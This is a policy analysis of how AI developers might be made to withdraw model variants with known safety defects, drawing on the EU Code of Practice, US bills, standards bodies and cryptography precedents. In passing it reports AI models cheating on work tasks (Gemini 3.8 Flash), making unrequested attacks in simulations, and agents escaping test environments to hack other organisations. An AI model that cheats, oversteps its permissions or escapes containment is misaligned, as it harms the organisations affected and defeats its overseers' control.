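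Two of the provisions concern the end of a model's life. If a developer or operator "decides to decommission a model", it must involve those responsible for the data and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. If it decides to transfer a model, it must dispose of its assets securely. Both duties apply only after such a decision, and no provision requires a developer or operator to decommission or transfer a model. The only withdrawal deadline in the document, 30 September 2026, applies to conflicting national standards.

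A provision on supply chains is more promising. An operator that chooses a model that is "not well-documented or secured" must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add mitigating controls and share the documentation with users. ETSI's example of a justification is that no other supplier was available. This is already a weak comparative rule, since an operator with access to a better model would find it harder to justify using the worse one. ETSI could strengthen the rule by rejecting the justification when the same developer offers a successor without the defect. ETSI also requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, for the model components they supply to others. A rule could use these hashes to identify exactly which files it covered, although they would not match an altered copy.

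However, the standard covers cybersecurity, so it clearly applies to a model that follows an attacker's hidden instructions but may not apply to one that cheats on office work.

In the United States, NIST is a government agency that consults widely but publishes its own text without a vote by members. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and organised around processes, but it addresses retirement more directly than most formal standards do. Organisations following it should have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. Each organisation decides for itself what the intended use is and whether a system has departed from it.

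Unlike NIST's framework, CAISI produces evidence about particular models. American developers also submit new models for government review, but this too is voluntary. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House was still urging Meta to join OpenAI, Google and others in submitting models. CAISI would be poorly suited to writing an international rule because of its links to American trade policy.

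The remaining candidates are industry groups. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Like GSMA's members, the forum's members could act on a decision at once. In March 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. That could help them recognise a deficient variant, but the agreement does not oblige anyone to withdraw a model. GSMA's members were operators that bought phones, so they had a use for a rule that restricted phone makers, whereas the forum's members would be restricting themselves.

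MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, is best known for benchmarks of computing speed. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a safety benchmark that grades chatbots from "poor" to "excellent" across 12 categories of hazard. Most of the grades compare a model with a reference system built from openly available models, and a model rates "poor" if it gives more than three times as many unacceptable answers as that system. MLCommons could therefore supply a threshold for a retirement rule fairly easily, but a "poor" grade has no consequence unless a customer or another organisation imposes one.

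| Body | Who belongs | How it decides | What its texts cover | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3GPP | Companies, through seven standards organisations | Consensus, with a final decision by the plenary | Product requirements | Prohibits A5/2 in phones |
| GSMA | Mobile operators and other companies | Through its own groups | Advice to operators | Advises against A5/2 |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies | National votes | Mostly management processes and terms | Names it as a stage |
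| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | National standards bodies | Public enquiry and national votes | Quality management in its first AI Act standard | Leaves it to the provider |
| ETSI | Companies, governments and others | National votes for European standards | Security duties for developers and operators | Secure deletion after the owner decides |
| NIST and CAISI | None; government bodies | Agency decision after consultation | Voluntary processes; tests of models | Mechanisms to deactivate systems |
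| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers | Agreement among members | Shared research and information | No common duty |
| MLCommons | Companies, universities and others | Working groups | Benchmarks | Grades without consequences |

ETSI is probably the best placed of these bodies to draft a rule, because it already writes requirements for AI models and has experience withdrawing a cipher. But AI developers could ignore its standard without losing access to anything they need. The text that constrains them most comes from outside the standards bodies.

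### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it at the European Commission's invitation, after several rounds of comments from developers, civil society and others. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by following it. Those that don't sign must show compliance another way.

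Its Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to between five and 15 companies. The chapter deals with "systemic" risks and requires developers to examine four in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The following account relies on the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

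Measure 4.2 contains the wording a retirement rule would need. If a model's risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably soon become so, the developer must restrict the model, keep it off the market, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary", before proceeding. It must also add safeguards and reassess the risks.

Measure 4.1 leaves the developer to define "acceptable" risk. The developer divides each risk into measurable tiers, usually based on what a model can do, explains which tiers it considers acceptable and why, and adds a safety margin. The AI Office sees the reasoning, but no common limit applies to every company. Two developers could therefore find the same defect in their models and reach different decisions without either breaking the Code.

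The Code's test is also absolute, in that a developer has to ask whether a model is safe enough, not whether it is worse than a model that could replace it. After 2003, A5/2 was both unsafe and worse than the ciphers that could replace it, but an old AI model could easily pass the Code's test while doing much worse than its successor. For example, Gray Swan found that Gemini 3.8 Flash often cheated. Google would have reason to consider such a result, because the Code lists "misalignment with human intent" among the possible sources of systemic risk. But however well Gemini 4 Neon did, Google would not have to withdraw Gemini 3.8 Flash unless the cheating made a systemic risk unacceptable by Google's own criteria.

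A developer must keep monitoring a model after release. Measure 7.6 requires the developer to revise its safety report if it has reason to think the original justification no longer holds. Reasons can include a serious incident or near miss, an incident involving a similar model, or an improvement in testing methods. The developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the revision. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. That routine duty lapses once better models have overtaken a variant, which is when a successor is likely to exist and retirement becomes practical.

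The Code sets deadlines for reporting accidents but none for withdrawing a model. A developer must tell the authorities within two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines are far shorter than anything in the history of A5/2.

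### How the Code compares one model with another

Appendix 2 of the Code does provide for comparing models, but developers use the comparison to get new models onto the market with less work. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model if three conditions hold. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on simple tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences. And the developer must know of no other difference, for example in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

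The Code exempts the developer of a qualifying model from arranging independent testing of the risk in question. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer is also exempt from sending routine six-monthly reports.

The reference model must normally have been through a full risk assessment, but a model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve without one. In both cases, the developer must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The AI Act similarly gives models released before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. 3GPP was also more lenient with older editions of its specifications, but it never used an old phone as evidence that a new one was safe.

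Suppose a developer fully assesses a large model, then releases a smaller one, relying on a comparison with the large model to skip some assessments. A year later, researchers find a serious defect in the large model, and it no longer qualifies as a reference. The developer then has six months to find another reference model for the smaller one or complete the skipped assessments. During that time, both models can stay on the market unless the developer judges their risks unacceptable.

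This six-month rule is the closest the Code comes to the reasoning behind the A5/2 ban, because a defect in one model creates a duty concerning another, though only a duty to re-examine it. To get a rule like 3GPP's, the EU would have to reverse the comparison and require a developer to withdraw a variant within a fixed time after offering a materially safer successor that could do the same work.

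The Code already contains most of the terms a retirement rule would need. Under the Code, one model can have many versions, with different tools, training or safeguards, and comparing models means comparing single versions. Developers must describe the versions they offer and how their risks differ. The experts who led the drafting also recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates in exceptional cases. A review could use the existing terms to add a retirement rule.

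### Who has signed

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, which had called the Code too restrictive according to TechInformed, was not on the list. TechInformed also noted that no Chinese company had signed, and DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba were still missing from the 2026 list.

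These absences matter a good deal for a retirement rule because CAISI's most detailed findings of weakness concern models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, which anyone can download. The signatories mostly serve their best models from their own computers or a partner's, where withdrawal is easiest. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares eight developers with the Code, lists a named risk framework for each of the five Western companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

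Developers have some incentive to sign the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But this incentive comes from the Commission's legal powers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes the Commission questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. Without the AI Act, the Code would have little more force than the industry's other promises.

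The signatories meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. In July 2026 they discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, in which a developer reserves the right to take more risk than it otherwise would if a competitor releases something potentially unsafe. The AI Office insisted that such clauses were for exceptional circumstances and needed safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Competition is also why developers might want a common retirement rule, since a company that withdraws a popular model alone may lose customers to a rival whose model is no safer.

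### Whether anything ties AI developers together

People use a chatbot by writing to it in ordinary language, so it doesn't have to work with other systems built to the same specification. A company can sell a successful model even if the only technical standards it shares with its competitors are the general ones of the internet.

AI agents do need shared interfaces. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools and data. OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year, and Anthropic then handed it to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. An agent that could not use the protocol would lose access to many tools, so developers have a commercial reason to support it, much as phone makers did with GSM.

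But the protocol covers messages between an AI application and a tool, and an agent that cheats on its work can still format those messages correctly. Tool owners could in principle refuse requests from a listed variant, as a network can refuse a phone without A5/1, but they would need reliable information about which model had sent each request. The idea is not far-fetched, since the Code mentions "model identifications" and "specialised communication protocols" as possible safeguards for agents, but tool owners would have to agree on a list and turn away paying customers.

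Shared interfaces can weaken a developer's incentive to follow a common rule. If customers can switch models easily, a deficient model is easier to withdraw, but customers can also leave a developer that follows the rule for one that ignores it.

AI developers have also signed several joint political commitments. In the Paris Call of November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised to have ways to shut models down. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the agreement had no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). A month later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among those that signed ten principles drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British conference organisation (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Meta, which rejected the EU's Code, joined five other companies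 in a White House accord. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes that accord as focused on audits and internal controls.

These agreements show that leading developers will sign the same document, but they differ greatly from a 3GPP specification. Phones that departed from the specification could stop working, whereas an AI model still works after its developer breaks a pledge. Developers can also promise to have a shutdown mechanism without agreeing on when to use it.

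### The danger of an unlawful agreement

Competition law limits how far developers can agree among themselves to retire models with known safety defects. Cartel laws forbid competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and a joint decision to withdraw products can look very much like such an agreement. It may push users of a cheap model towards a more expensive one, and it may hurt a small developer that has no successor to offer.

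The leading American case on standards concerned electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 its members voted on whether the code should allow plastic conduit. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies had recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which failed 394 to 390. Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit, sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, an amount that antitrust law triples.

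Allied Tube argued that the law protected its campaign as an attempt to influence government. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the US Supreme Court rejected this defence because the association was private and some of its members had a financial interest in keeping a competitor out. The Court observed that agreeing on a product standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". But it accepted that safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure prevents interested members from biasing the result.

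The steel companies had not broken the association's rules, so a developer could not rely on following the correct procedure. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic voted for a 5% limit on Gray Swan's cheating test. By Gray Swan's estimates, their best models would pass, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash would fail. The limit might be sensible, but Google could point out that its competitors had chosen a number that their own products met and its products did not.

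Congress gave standards bodies some protection from antitrust suits in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. In a suit over a body's standards work, the court must weigh the benefits of the conduct against the harm to competition, and may not treat the conduct as automatically illegal. A body that has notified the antitrust authorities in time pays only actual damages instead of triple damages. To qualify, it must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus.

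The act does not extend this protection to participating companies, so Allied Tube would still have faced triple damages. A group open only to large developers, such as the Frontier Model Forum, would probably have trouble meeting the conditions. A formal standards body could meet them more easily.

EU law takes a similar position. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally raises no problem if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. An agreement that fails one of these tests is not automatically illegal, but the parties have to examine its effects and may have to justify it. The guidelines treat it as a serious restriction of competition if a manufacturers' association sets a standard and then pressures others not to sell products that don't meet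 it.

A standard can include a ban and still meet the condition that nobody has to comply. 3GPP's prohibition on A5/2 was voluntary in this sense, because operators could decide whether to buy a phone that did not conform. An AI standards body could likewise specify that a variant above a certain failure rate does not conform, and let each developer, host and customer decide what to do about it. A pact among developers to withdraw their models on the same day would be much riskier.

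A European decision about washing machines suggests that even a direct agreement can sometimes be lawful. Manufacturers and importers with more than 95% of European sales had agreed to stop making or importing the least energy-efficient machines. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission found that the agreement restricted competition but allowed it because saving electricity benefited buyers and the environment. Like the A5/2 ban, the agreement removed the worst versions of a product when better ones already existed. Its benefits were easier to measure than those of retiring an AI model, because different people can meter a machine's electricity use and get the same result.

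These precedents point to several safeguards for an AI rule:

- Small developers, publishers of open-weight models, customers and independent researchers should be able to take part, and no commercial group should be able to decide the outcome alone.
- The body should fix its tests and limits before it knows which products will fail, publish its reasons, and give a developer a way to appeal.
- A developer should be free to repair a variant instead of withdrawing it, and the rule should cover no more than the defect requires.
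- Companies should make their own decisions about prices, replacements and customers, and should not discuss them in the meetings.

JTC 21 would need to be more open. A civil society organisation complained to the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, that the bodies writing the AI standards need not disclose who works on them and do not publish minutes. It also complained that the Commission had not ensured a balance of interests, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*. Anjinho has asked the Commission for improvements, as the European Ombudsman announced on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). A developer forced to retire a product under a standard written in this way would have obvious grounds to challenge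 it.

Safeguards such as open participation and a right of appeal would make a rule slower to write and probably weaker, because a company with a deficient model could help write it and could delay it by appealing. But without these safeguards, a standards body may not learn how a rule would affect the companies that have to follow it. SA3 banned A5/2 without knowing what the change would mean for the GSM operators that had only that cipher.

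Under EU law, companies remain responsible for an anticompetitive agreement that an authority merely encouraged, so developers would still face legal risk if they agreed on model withdrawals in the Code's taskforce, even with the AI Office as chair. They would be better protected if the EU wrote the retirement rule into the Code itself and each developer then decided separately whether to sign.

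## What could make AI developers comply

A ban on a model variant works only if somebody refuses to accept it. Mobile operators did this for phones by asking for a certificate before they accepted a handset. Nobody has that kind of control over AI models in general, but regulators, auditors, customers, insurers and cloud companies can each withhold something developers want.

### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

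The European Commission has the most direct power. It alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the Commission may "request" that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". The AI Office has held its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

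Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that does not carry out a requested measure up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with sales of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion, which is probably more than an old variant earns.

It is less clear how much evidence the Commission would need to have a model withdrawn. It can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not repeat that condition for withdrawal. It would be strange if the harsher measure required less evidence, so a developer could argue in court that the condition applies to both. The Commission would also have to justify each withdrawal separately, whereas 3GPP's ban on A5/2 covered every manufacturer at once.

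The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before making a request. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. This could work well for retiring a model. In 2006 phone manufacturers pledged to support dropping A5/2 by the end of the year, and nothing happened to those that missed the date. An AI developer that made a binding commitment under Article 93 to withdraw a variant by a certain date would break the law if it kept selling the variant after that.

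Harmonised standards could add pressure because developers that follow them are presumed to comply with the law. If JTC 21 wrote a standard for general-purpose models that included a rule on retiring deficient variants, a developer that ignored the rule would lose that presumption and have to prove its compliance another way. The standard would make keeping the variant more troublesome without forbidding it. For now, developers of general-purpose models can use the Code of Practice to show compliance.

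The Commission has not yet fully tested these powers. In October 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents that summer in which their AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this the first test of enforcement. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

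The case may depend on an exemption for research, since both companies' agents escaped during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers doubt the Act covers such incidents. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption would matter less for a variant already on sale, but it could allow a developer to withdraw a variant from customers and keep using it in its own laboratory.

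### Auditors under the White House accord

The closest thing the United States has to a common scheme is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. Each has until 31 December to set up its own safety monitoring team and engage an outside auditor, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 January 2027 each is to have "minimum internal standards" for its safety controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

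The controls are relevant to known defects because they are supposed to monitor models' alignment and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". UK AISI found roughly this behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, which made unrequested attacks in simulations. An auditor who saw similar results for a model on sale could report them to the company's board.

Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the accord's pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The phrase "internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own, so one auditor could fail a variant for a defect that another auditor accepts in a competitor's model.

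An auditor can refuse to give a company a clean report. A refusal would matter, as a failed test did for phones, if large customers or cloud companies demanded to see the report. But Microsoft and Amazon, which both sell other developers' models, are not among the six signatories.

A company that breaks its pledge could still face legal trouble. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead the task force. American consumer law lets the commission act against companies that mislead the public, so it might have a case against a developer that advertised safety controls it did not have. Its case would be weaker against a developer that openly kept selling a deficient variant, because the accord contains no promise to withdraw such variants.

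### American proposals to let the government block a model

Two competing proposals would give the US government an explicit power to stop a model. One is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The other is a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress when Politico published it in October. Both use roughly the same threshold of harm, but they differ over who decides.

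| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary, after a written finding | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| Harm required | 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| How near the harm must be | Imminent | Foreseeable and imminent |
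| Outside evaluators | Licensed, for the largest developers | Registered, but not licensed |

Under Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a model's development, its release or its use inside the company. An order would last 45 days at first and then 90, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. A developer that disobeyed would risk $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Canary, a group preparing comments for the bill's sponsors, welcomes this power in its analysis *Congress moves at tech pace* but finds weaknesses in the provisions around it. Only the evaluators of about five very large developers would have to refer a dangerous model to the department, and the Secretary would not have to act on a referral. The bill also provides no money and no power to demand documents.

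Anthropic's draft would make it harder to block a model. To justify a block, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The court would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

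Critics also faulted the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the developers they assess. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, added that under the draft the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. That would prevent the department from adopting a retirement rule, even if a standards body wrote one. Hashim credited the draft with better provisions on developers' own security. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's wording on overriding state laws, which it called "not precise enough."

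There is a reasonable argument for involving a court. The Institute for Law & AI considers it a serious problem that the government might use legally doubtful existing powers against an AI company without due process. A minister who can switch off a model could also use that power against a company for political reasons. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this danger by providing a quick hearing at which the government must prove its case. A court could supervise the government without a rule that lists only the disadvantages of blocking.

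Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for more than the leaked draft contains. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training and make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Karpf (2026), writing from a different political position, had already responded to Amodei's first essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He questioned whether the industry should police itself and noted that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow. A rule that benefits a developer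 may still be right, but the developer's interest is a good reason for somebody else to choose the limits.

Testing before release can also fail for lack of staff. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examined a proposal for compulsory evaluations by CAISI. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

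The larger difficulty for a retirement rule is that these proposals are meant to stop a disaster that is about to happen. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most of Gray Swan's runs, but nobody has shown that the cheating is about to injure 50 people. DeepSeek's R1-0528 would probably not meet the threshold either, although CAISI found it far easier to misuse than American models. A5/2 would almost certainly have fallen below it too, since GSMA proposed the ban without citing any interception of a real call. An order under the FRONTIER Act would also have to end once the danger had passed, whereas 3GPP banned A5/2 permanently.

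### Public buyers and insurers

A government does not need a special law to refuse to buy a product. Its contracts could bar suppliers from using a listed variant and require them to replace it within a set time. The FRONTIER Act would override some state AI laws but leave states free to set conditions for the AI they buy.

Public bodies can quickly exclude a named product. Texas, New York and Virginia all banned DeepSeek from government devices within about a month of R1's release in January 2025. But their main concern was a Chinese company's access to data, and CAISI did not publish its test results until September, so the bans do not show that officials would act on a technical finding about an American product.

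A government purchasing contract covers only the government's own use. Mobile operators, by contrast, bought phones to sell to the public, so their conditions affected what ordinary customers got. A ministry that rejects a model variant protects its own staff, but the developer can still offer it to everyone else. Suppliers may also build a variant into other software without telling the buyer, so a rule would have to cover the models inside a product as well as those a government buys directly.

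Insurers can influence companies more generally by refusing to cover them or charging them more. They also have a financial reason to care which variant a customer uses if one is more likely to cause an expensive accident. But they need records of past losses to set a price, and new models arrive faster than such records accumulate.

Insurers could more easily exclude AI altogether. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by the insurance data company Verisk, to general liability policies. An insurer that excludes every model gives its customer no reason to move from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Neon. It would do more for safety by covering AI on the condition that the customer stops using a listed variant within, say, 90 days. Large companies could avoid that condition by carrying the risk themselves.

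### How browsers enforced the bans on RC4 and SHA-1

On the web, private companies have enforced a standards body's ban. Browsers and websites secure their connections with a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS). As in GSM, one side sends a list of the ciphers it supports and the other picks one. RC4, a cipher first described in 1987, was a popular choice for years.

In February 2015 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, prohibited the RC4 cipher in TLS. RFC 7465, *Prohibiting RC4 Cipher Suites* (Popov, 2015), forbids browsers to offer RC4 and servers to select it. If a browser offers nothing else, the server must end the connection. This was stricter than the A5/2 ban, under which a new phone could still connect to an old network without encryption.

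The IETF also acted at an earlier stage, when Popov described attacks as "on the verge of becoming practically exploitable". The attack he cites needed about 67 million sessions or 14 billion encryptions. Researchers could break A5/2 in less than a second before the industry began to remove it. Popov also listed the 18 cipher combinations that the ban covered, including four "export" versions with 40-bit keys, so its scope was clear.

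The IETF had no certification scheme and could not make anyone obey, so the browser makers did the enforcing. On 1 September 2015, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all announced that they would drop RC4 (Microsoft, 2015). VentureBeat's *Google, Microsoft, and Mozilla will drop RC4 support* reported that about 0.08% of Firefox users still relied on the cipher. Servers that supported only RC4 would stop working in the major browsers.

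Acting together mattered because users tend to blame the browser when a website fails to open. A company that blocked RC4 alone could have lost users to a competitor that still allowed it. Even so, Microsoft announced in March 2016 that it was postponing its planned April switch-off of RC4 "based on customer feedback" (Microsoft, 2016). It made the change in August, matching the latest versions of Chrome and Firefox (Microsoft, 2016). The three browser makers took about 18 months after the IETF's ban to drop RC4, less than half the time between GSMA's proposal on A5/2 and the last of 3GPP's bans.

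SHA-1 was harder to remove because a third group of companies, called certificate authorities, was involved. They issue and sign certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity. The authority signs a short fingerprint of the certificate, computed with SHA-1. If a forger could produce another document with the same fingerprint, the signature would be valid for that document too.

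The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree common rules, banned new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. Chrome, Edge and Firefox then all aimed to reject existing ones from 1 January 2017, according to VentureBeat's *Google will drop SHA-1 encryption from Chrome by January 1, 2017*. Google scheduled Chrome's change for the end of that month, more than eleven years after SHA-1 first showed signs of weakness, but gave companies until 2019 to replace certificates on their private networks, according to Whalley's *SHA-1 Certificates in Chrome* (2016).

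### WoSign's backdated certificates

WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, got round the 2016 deadline by issuing SHA-1 certificates in January but dating them December 2015, so that browsers checking the date would accept them. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* puts the number at probably 67.

Mozilla detected WoSign's backdating from the dates on its certificates. It examined 939 SHA-1 certificates with the same expiry date and found 66 that started on a Sunday. Four of those started on a Sunday that was a working day in China, and the other 62 started on 20 December 2015, an ordinary Sunday. Three certificates also contained timestamps from public logs, which proved that WoSign had issued them in January. In its own report, WoSign considered 64 certificates and described 47 of them as "normal SHA-1 orders".

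In October 2016, Mozilla announced its penalty in *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates*. Firefox would reject any certificate dated after 21 October from WoSign or a second authority, StartCom. WoSign could have evaded this by backdating certificates again, so Mozilla warned that it would immediately and permanently withdraw all trust if that happened. Apple and Google took similar action, and Microsoft (2017) followed the next year.

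Backdating was only part of WoSign's misconduct. It had also bought StartCom without disclosing the purchase, and both companies denied the purchase and the backdating until Mozilla had collected proof. WoSign had also issued a certificate for a domain belonging to GitHub, a site for sharing software, without GitHub's permission. Whalley (2016), in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, cited a pattern of incidents, so it is unclear whether 67 backdated certificates alone would have led to the same penalty.

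The penalty hurt website owners who had done nothing wrong. Google let some existing certificates keep working for a time so that their owners could replace them, but Ristic (2017) reported that many sites with certificates from the two authorities had begun to experience disruption.

Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young Hong Kong, WoSign's auditor, which had missed several violations. The White House accord has no such sanction. If an AI company hires a careless auditor, no outside body has a comparable power to refuse the auditor's reports.

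AI developers might use similar tricks to evade a retirement rule. If the rule covered only variants released after a certain date, a developer might present a new variant as an old one. If it named a particular variant, the developer might change it slightly and sell it under another name. Anyone could compare the dates on WoSign's certificates with a public log, but customers of a served model have no such record.

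### Whether cloud companies could act as browsers did

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models from many developers through their large cloud businesses. If all three stopped offering a model with a known safety defect, a lot of business customers would lose the most convenient way to use it. The companies already retire older models on published dates, so they would not need a new process to remove a defective one.

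But developers can reach customers without the cloud catalogues. A website whose certificate fails in the main browsers loses nearly all its visitors, because people have few other ways to reach it. An AI developer, however, can sell a model directly through its own service, and customers can install an open-weight model on an ordinary rented cloud computer. A cloud company could forbid such installations in its contracts, but to enforce the rule it might have to inspect what customers run on its machines, which many customers would not tolerate.

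The cloud companies also have more to lose than the browser makers did. Browser makers lost little by rejecting WoSign's certificates, since websites could buy equivalent ones elsewhere. But a ban on Gemini 3.8 Flash would require Google to drop its own product. Amazon and Microsoft build models too. Amazon and Google have also invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Each company could therefore gain by being strict with some developers and lenient with others.

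A company that removed only its competitors' models would face the same suspicion as the steel makers who voted against plastic conduit. It could reduce that suspicion by using an independent body's list instead of choosing which variants to remove. Competition law would still require each company to decide for itself whether to use the list.

Mozilla's role would be hard to fill. Mozilla belongs to a non-profit foundation and published its evidence against WoSign in detail. Google worked with it on a public investigation, and both reached the same conclusion. None of the three cloud companies is as independent of the products it would have to judge. A testing organisation could supply the evidence, but it would have no catalogue to remove a model from.

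Cloud companies might find it easier to withdraw a deficient variant gradually than all at once. They could first stop offering it to new customers, much as browsers began by rejecting WoSign's new certificates, and give existing customers a few months to move. The RC4 case suggests that withdrawal is easiest when hardly anyone still uses the old product. Customers would be more resistant to losing a popular and cheap variant, and Microsoft's delay over RC4 shows that even a small group of customers can postpone a change.

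DeepSeek's R1 would be a useful first case. Microsoft and Amazon both began offering it within two weeks of its release in January 2025, well before CAISI published its tests. They would lose little by removing it, because better models are available and they have no stake in DeepSeek comparable to those in OpenAI and Anthropic. But removing it would not show whether they would also remove a model they had built or financed.

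## What withdrawal does to served, hosted and downloaded models

A5/2 disappeared gradually, as people replaced the phones that contained it. A deficient AI model can disappear much faster or not at all, depending on who holds the copies.

### How long the old phones lasted

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how long A5/2 stayed in people's pockets. Suppose that phones last three years on average, and that in any month owners are equally likely to replace any phone, whatever its age. If no new phone contains the cipher, the share of the old phones still in use after t years is:

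share = e^(−t/3)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The formula gives 37% after three years, 14% after six and 5% after nine.

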